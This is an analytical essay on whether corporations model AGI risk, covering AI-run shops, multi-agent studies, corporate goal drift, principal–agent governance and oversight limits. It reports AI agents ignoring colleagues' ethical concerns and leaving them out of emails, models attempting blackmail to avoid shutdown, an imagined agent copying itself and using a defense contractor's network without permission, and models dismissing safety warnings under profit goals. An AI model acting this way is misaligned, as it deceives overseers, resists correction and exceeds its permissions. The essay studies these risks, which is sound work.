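Within a year Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). According to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment* (2026), these have no human decision-makers. A lead agent acts as a "mechanical CEO", and agents under it handle purchasing, customers and logistics. At the San Francisco store, an agent called Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. A startup called Skyfall AI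 first tested its system on the computer game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*. It wants to buy an online business for up to $1 million and gradually hand over pricing, marketing and finance to AI (Gil, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, 2026).

These businesses are tiny, and much of what is known about them comes from the companies that sell the technology. But they do show that a shop can make decisions without a person taking part at any stage. In his argument about latency, Miles assumes this can't happen.

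### Do teams of AI agents have the same limits?

If software workers shared none of the weaknesses of human organizations, a team of them should easily beat one working alone. Researchers have tested this directly and found that the teams had problems similar to those in human offices.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave programming jobs to teams of one to five agents, all running the same model. Each job had twenty parts, and the researchers varied how many of them depended on one another. As Amdahl's law predicts, teams saved the most time on jobs with mostly independent parts and almost none on mostly serial ones. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When the agents divided up the work themselves, it was 0.88, which is slower than one agent working alone. These agents edited the same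 files at the same time and overwrote each other's work.

This counts against Arbital's picture of perfectly coordinated copies, at least for current systems. Two copies of a model may have the same goal and still interfere with each other's work, because neither has information about what the other is doing. Patel expects future copies to exchange their internal states directly, which would help, but the agents in this experiment had to send each other messages, as people do.

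How much a team helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could look into news, filings and operations separately, the best kind of team did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in a crafting game, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, lay out the materials and craft it. Teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, and used up their budget discussing the task. Across all six sets of tasks, the average benefit of using a team was about zero.

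*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of Miles's ideas about team size. A hundred agents worked on hard technical problems each alone, in one big team, or in ten separate teams of ten, and an automatic checker picked the best answer. The ten small teams beat the hundred lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat the big team on all four tasks where the researchers tested both. The big team did worse with 100 agents than with 64.

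Wang and colleagues explain this with the same formula that solves Miles's toy model, in which each extra attempt adds less than the one before. But they also found that collaboration, which his model leaves out, can help beyond providing more answers to choose from, as it did for Krush and Khalifman. On one task, the best of ten lone agents scored 69 on average, while ten agents sharing notes scored 79.

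Their results also suggest that faster thinking is not always a large advantage. On the same task, giving a lone agent twelve hours instead of six raised its average score from 52.0 to only 52.7, while two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points for the same cost. Running a model twice as fast is much like giving it twice as long, so extra speed would have helped this model little. Arbital's argument about fast serial thinking applies only to an AI that can keep making progress when it has more time.

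Teams of AI agents can also develop the bad habits of companies. Shen and colleagues had AI consultancies and software teams work on tasks where the most profitable answer was unethical, such as increasing a bank's lending profits. Teams running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 got better business results than a single copy of the same model, but followed Anthropic's ethical guidelines less closely. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored the concerns and then left them out of the emails. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished on most tasks, though not on one that rewarded recommending fake news. OpenAI's models showed little gap. The problem may therefore lie in particular models rather than in AI organizations in general, but the results still give reason to doubt that a firm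 made of a thousand copies of one well-behaved worker would behave well.

### Taking people out of the chain

Liang applies Amdahl's law to companies, treating the decisions that need human judgment as the serial part, which software can't speed up. If those decisions take up a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast software can make the company only ten times as fast. Removing people from those decisions removes this limit, so competition may push companies to do it even when human judgment is worth having.

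Miles's limit on latency then no longer applies to decisions. His limit on recognizing good ideas changes too, since nobody at the top has to understand an idea like AlphaGo's move 37 before the company acts on it. The company would depend on the AI's judgment, which is an improvement only if that judgment is better than a human manager's. Otherwise, the AI would make the same mistakes sooner. A large staff of copies would do little to make up for poor judgment. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so choosing the best idea from a thousand copies gains less than choosing the best from a thousand different people.

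Software may get through each step of a serial task faster, but it still has to do the steps in order. Physical processes also limit how fast it can work. Liang gives the example of a drug that an AI designs in seconds but that still needs years of clinical trials. Luna has to wait for people to apply for a job, however fast it can read their résumés, and it hired two people because the shop needed someone to do physical work. A government would therefore still have time to act against an AI-run company that needs factories or trials, but much less time to act against one that does all its business on computers.

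## Do corporations want the wrong things, and would the ways we restrain them work on AI?

Having time to act against an AI-run company helps only if people can tell what it is trying to do and have a way to stop it. Miles ended his video by asking whether corporations are misaligned and promised to answer in the next one, but no such video has turned up.

Miles's only remark on the subject, early in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*, is that companies' stated goals aren't exactly the goals they pursue. A company can be misaligned because its official goal is bad for other people, or because it has drifted toward a goal nobody chose. Drift isn't always harmful. If employees hold back from a profitable plan because they find it cruel, the company fails at its official goal, but the public is better off.

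### Goals that nobody chose

In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Daniel Hillis (2015) wrote that people designed governments and corporations to serve the common good, but did so imperfectly, so the organizations developed goals of their own. He said no intelligent chief executive believes that the company efficiently serves its shareholders. He still thought organizations were worth having, since seven billion people couldn't feed themselves without them.

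Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, a talk for the website Edge, was more worried. He said that corporations don't exactly serve their founders, shareholders, employees or customers, and that none of these groups controls them. One of his examples is Facebook, whose business model helped conspiracy theory groups flourish although nobody there decided that it should. But that is a side effect. A company with a goal keeps working toward it when something gets in the way. The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave a better example in the discussion. A small restaurant wants to make money and survive, but a huge chain can also try to influence restaurant regulation and its customers' tastes. As companies grow, they often come to want control of their surroundings.

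To show that no individual can control a corporation, Hillis cites the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. In Hillis's version, a controller needs at least as many states as the thing it controls. Ashby's own version is about keeping an outcome steady. Suppose that *D* different disturbances can occur, that the controller has *R* possible responses, and that no one response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Then

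number of possible outcomes ≥ *D*/*R*.

If a system faces 100 possible disturbances and its controller has only 10 responses, at least 10 outcomes remain possible. A large company can go wrong in far more ways than its chief executive has responses, so the chief executive can't control everything it does.

But Ashby's law supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hillis draws, because it counts only differences that affect the outcome. A thermostat with two settings can keep a room warm because hardly any of the countless possible arrangements of air molecules affect the temperature. Similarly, one official may be able to control whether a factory stays open without controlling anything else about the company.

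Hillis thinks people should work out how to control corporations before they worry about hypothetical AI, because corporations already exist and ought to be easier to control. Corporations are a reasonable place to start, but putting them first makes sense only if AI is far off or fairly harmless, and Hillis doesn't argue for either. Arbital calls it derailing to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

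The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people became healthier and had fewer accidents as corporations and modern states spread. On average people did better, she said, though someone watching these superhuman agents appear might have expected them to frustrate individuals' goals. She saw no principle that would make corporate goals misaligned. Hillis answered that it depends on the balance of power. People can still influence corporations, he said, but technology has done more to help large companies coordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence them.

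Gopnik and Hillis could both be right. A drug company that cares only about money will still make people healthier if selling good drugs is the easiest way to earn it. Gopnik's evidence is about results, and companies can produce good results without good goals as long as they have to offer people something in return for their money. Hillis worries that a powerful enough company might not have to. Similarly, an AI that behaves well while it depends on people might stop behaving well once it no longer needs them.

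### What holds companies back

According to Arbital, companies probably don't pursue any goal very consistently. Executives sometimes pass up profits because they fear legal trouble or have other things going on in their lives. Companies sometimes fight to survive, but sometimes their managers respond lazily to competition. Some, such as tobacco companies, have treated outsiders psychopathically. But even a tobacco company consists of people, who might balk if it tried to turn them into paperclips.

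The tobacco example also shows the limits of this restraint, because people who would refuse to destroy themselves were willing to sell cigarettes to strangers for decades. Employees' reluctance protects the public best against disasters that would also hit the employees, such as human extinction, the case that worries AI safety researchers most.

An AI with no human parts has no people inside it who could refuse to carry out a harmful plan. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful orders, but whether it will refuse depends on whether the training worked, which is the alignment problem again. If all the staff are copies of one model, a flaw that makes one copy go along with a bad plan will probably affect the others. People outside could still refuse to work for the AI or sell it supplies, but this would restrain it only while it needs them. Hillis points out that software has already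 weakened employees' ability to restrain ordinary companies. An employee could once ignore a policy that was unkind or made no sense, but now the computer often enforces it, and the employee can't help even if they want to.

Arbital also notes that penalties can fall on managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the people who took the greatest legal risks wouldn't receive all of the benefit. A simple model of deterrence shows why this matters. A manager who cares only about money and punishment will avoid a crime if

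*p* · *L* > *s* · *G*,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is the manager's personal loss if caught, *G* is the company's gain and *s* is the manager's share of it. Suppose a crime would earn the company $100 million, of which the manager would get 1%, and there is a 10% chance of a prison sentence that the manager would pay $20 million to avoid. The manager expects to gain $1 million and lose $2 million, so the crime isn't worth it. If the company made the decision as a single mind and risked only a $20 million fine, it would expect to gain $100 million and lose $2 million.

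An AI that runs a company is more like that single mind. It has no private life to protect, and if the company's goal is its own, the company's whole gain is a reason for it to commit the crime. A fine deters it only if losing the money would set back its goals. Prison has no obvious equivalent for an AI, though people might be able to shut it down or retrain it.

Companies also have to deal with governments, trading partners and other companies of similar ability. Several AI systems might restrain one another in the same way if they had similar abilities and didn't join forces. But an AI far more capable than everyone else would have little need to bargain. Arbital's example is an AI that doesn't need to cooperate with its opponents because it can take them apart and use their atoms.

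These restraints often fail even on human companies. Stross said in his 2017 talk that the law now suits corporate persons better than human ones. His main example of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it, is cars. Mass car ownership depends on fuel stations and roads, and it encourages spread-out suburbs, where buses and trams work badly. He said carmakers pay lobbyists, and bribes when they can get away with it, to get laws that favor cars. He also said Britain closed many branch railway lines in the 1960s while road building surged. According to Stross, Ernest Marples, the transport minister behind the closures, made a fortune from shares in motorway builders, and Stross sarcastically implied that the two were connected.

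Stross insinuates that Marples's shares affected the policy but gives no evidence. The general point about lobbying is stronger. Hillis notes that companies can track the details of bills going through Congress in ways no individual can. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers adds in lecture slides that companies can live forever, accumulate unlimited wealth, spend it on politics and get lenient punishment for serious crimes. An AI with money could use the same methods, but it might not need to, because companies that profit from AI have their own reasons to fight regulation. Strine (2025), in a law article on corporate use of AI, warns against letting corporations undermine that regulation.

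### Hiring an agent you can't fully watch

Miles's third camp can accept that these restraints are imperfect and still hope to learn from them. The Foresight Institute introduced *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, a podcast episode with the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, by saying that even if nobody knows how to align AGI yet, "we do have experience in aligning organizations with our goals".

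Much of that experience concerns what economists call the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, to act on their behalf. The agent usually has other interests and knows more about the work, so they can pursue those interests without the principal noticing. The usual remedies are to reward good results, monitor the agent and punish misconduct.

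Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this theory to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't settle which methods are allowed, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it can hand work to other agents. The same problems arise with human assistants, and the law has dealt with them for centuries. But Kolt thinks rewards, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents, because people can't interpret how they make decisions and because they act so fast and at such a large scale. He argues for new technical and legal systems that make the agents' activity visible and establish who is liable for it.

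Rewards are especially hard to apply to AI. A bonus works on a manager because the manager already wants money. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) argues that AI systems have no self-interest in the traditional sense and feel no remorse. In this view, an AI causes trouble by following its objective literally instead of doing what the principal meant. If that is right, bonuses and threats would have little effect, and the solution has to be a better objective or better training.

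Roberto Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, looked for lessons in the crisis at OpenAI that November, when the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. OpenAI had put its profit-seeking business under the control of a nonprofit, so investors had no formal say. But as Matteo Gatti explains in a 2024 Jotwell review of the article, Microsoft could get around this by offering to hire Altman and key members of his team, which was much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Tallarita also thought a company with a perfect ban on pursuing profit would struggle to raise money, because investors would prefer companies that were vaguer about it.

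In 2025 the Harvard Law Review, in *Artificial Intelligence*, connected the crisis with "amoral drift", Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for how market pressure and weak legal protections slowly destroy a company's social mission. It credits Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI couldn't replace with bringing Altman back. So employees' power to refuse, which can restrain a company, here helped defeat the board that was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit.

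Tallarita's most serious warning is that the last resort in corporate governance may fail with AI. No contract can foresee everything, so someone must have the right to decide whatever it leaves out. The owner of a dangerous factory can use that right to close it, but the owner of an uncontrollable AI may be unable to turn it off, despite having the legal right to do so. Tallarita thinks that better boards, with more varied directors and more open argument, could help for a while. In the end he wants governments to impose controls like those on nuclear proliferation. Hinks (2023) reports in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* that he called this a "historic task".

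### Giving an AI something to lose

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more hopeful that incentives can restrain AI. They argue that AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, and cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. If an AI has goals, a penalty that hinders those goals can deter it, whether or not it feels anything.

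It is hard to know which AI to punish. In one of their imagined cases, a man asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one was responsible.

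Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other AI agents. Nothing would legally count as the A-corp's action without the certificate, so investigators could trace every such action to the owner. AI agents need computing power to act, and the A-corp would own the computers and the money, so its managers would have a reason to keep out agents that might misuse them. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would have stable, coherent goals and would obey the law because fines would reduce what they can achieve.

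This would help with AI agents that depend on property the law can take away, but much less with an AI that could hide its resources or take what it needs by force. Even an A-corp that could do neither would sometimes break the law, because it would have reason to whenever the expected fine was smaller than the gain.

The proposal would also remove some of the inconsistency that makes human companies safer. According to Arbital, it helps that managers can be lazy, frightened or distracted, and that employees have their own reasons to object. The process that Arbel and colleagues describe would favor managers that keep such agents out. The resulting company would be easier to punish, but also closer to a paperclip maximizer than any ordinary company.

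### When overseers can't judge the work

Fines and lawsuits require someone to recognize misconduct. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance have always assumed that the people in charge and those under them have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests this by imagining a superintelligent AI that has a limited role in government and at least tries to do its job. The arrangement fails four of his six conditions for good governance. He thinks better institutions might deal with some of the problems, but others would need new political theory.

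His comparison with central banks shows the problem. Legislators often know less than central bankers, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. With a superintelligence, all these checks would depend on overseers judging work they can't follow, so they would tend to fail together. Three checks that each miss 10% of problems will all miss the same problem only 0.1% of the time if they fail independently, but 10% of the time if they always fail together.

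Rost's argument is strongest where results are hard to measure. People can tell whether a power station designed by an AI produces electricity without following the AI's reasoning. But he points out that a superintelligence could influence the measurements people use to judge it, and that it might be the only one able to tell whether those measurements still reflect anything people care about. He also considers only a single AI, and says that several with different objectives might check one another.

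### Telling an AI to maximize profit

Companies can already find out what happens when they give their own goals to today's AI. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight language models to act as a financial assistant at an imaginary maker of cleaning products with $85 million in revenue. Each model read one of three reports with an ambiguous warning sign. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the threshold for telling the board.

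In some trials, the instructions added that the model's primary objective was to maximize the company's profitability, and told it not to report routine variation or miss serious risks. Another version spelled out the costs of both mistakes. Each combination of model, report and instructions was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three models, one of them among the eight tested, judged the answers.

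| | No profit goal | Profit goal | Profit goal, with costs of both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that dismissed the risk | – | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Answers that recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Answers that noted the risk, then dismissed it for financial reasons | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

The models acknowledged the danger in their written reasoning more than 99% of the time. But with a profit goal they rated the same facts as less severe, and they used profit as a reason to report the problem in 46% of trials, down from 56%. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk about 21 percentage points more often, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly changed. In a small follow-up, making o4-mini reason for longer cut the increase from about 20 points to 3.

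So also tried other objectives on four of the models, without the advice about reporting too much or too little. Telling them to maximize growth raised dismissals by 9.7 points, and asking for "sound business judgment" raised them by 7.2. Telling them to put safety first changed almost nothing. So takes this as evidence that the models weren't merely following instructions, because if they were, the safety instruction should have made them more cautious. But the models may already have been giving safety as much weight as they could. It is also hard to distinguish following instructions from misalignment here, because a company that asks for profit probably does want some alarms ignored, though not the important ones.

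The experiment covers only borderline cases, and every model reported an obvious danger regardless of its instructions. It also had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that the models were worse than managers with the same profit goal. Still, a board can't act on a warning it never receives, and a single paragraph about profit stopped about one warning in five.

AI models can also bring in goals from outside the company. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, found that alignment training shifts how models rank the interests of different groups in business decisions, and that leading commercial models can keep making the same recommendations even when the circumstances give good reason to change them. He concludes that a company that chooses an AI supplier is also partly choosing whose interests come first, and that better prompts can't undo this. The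 company's actual goals would then depend partly on how its supplier trained the model.
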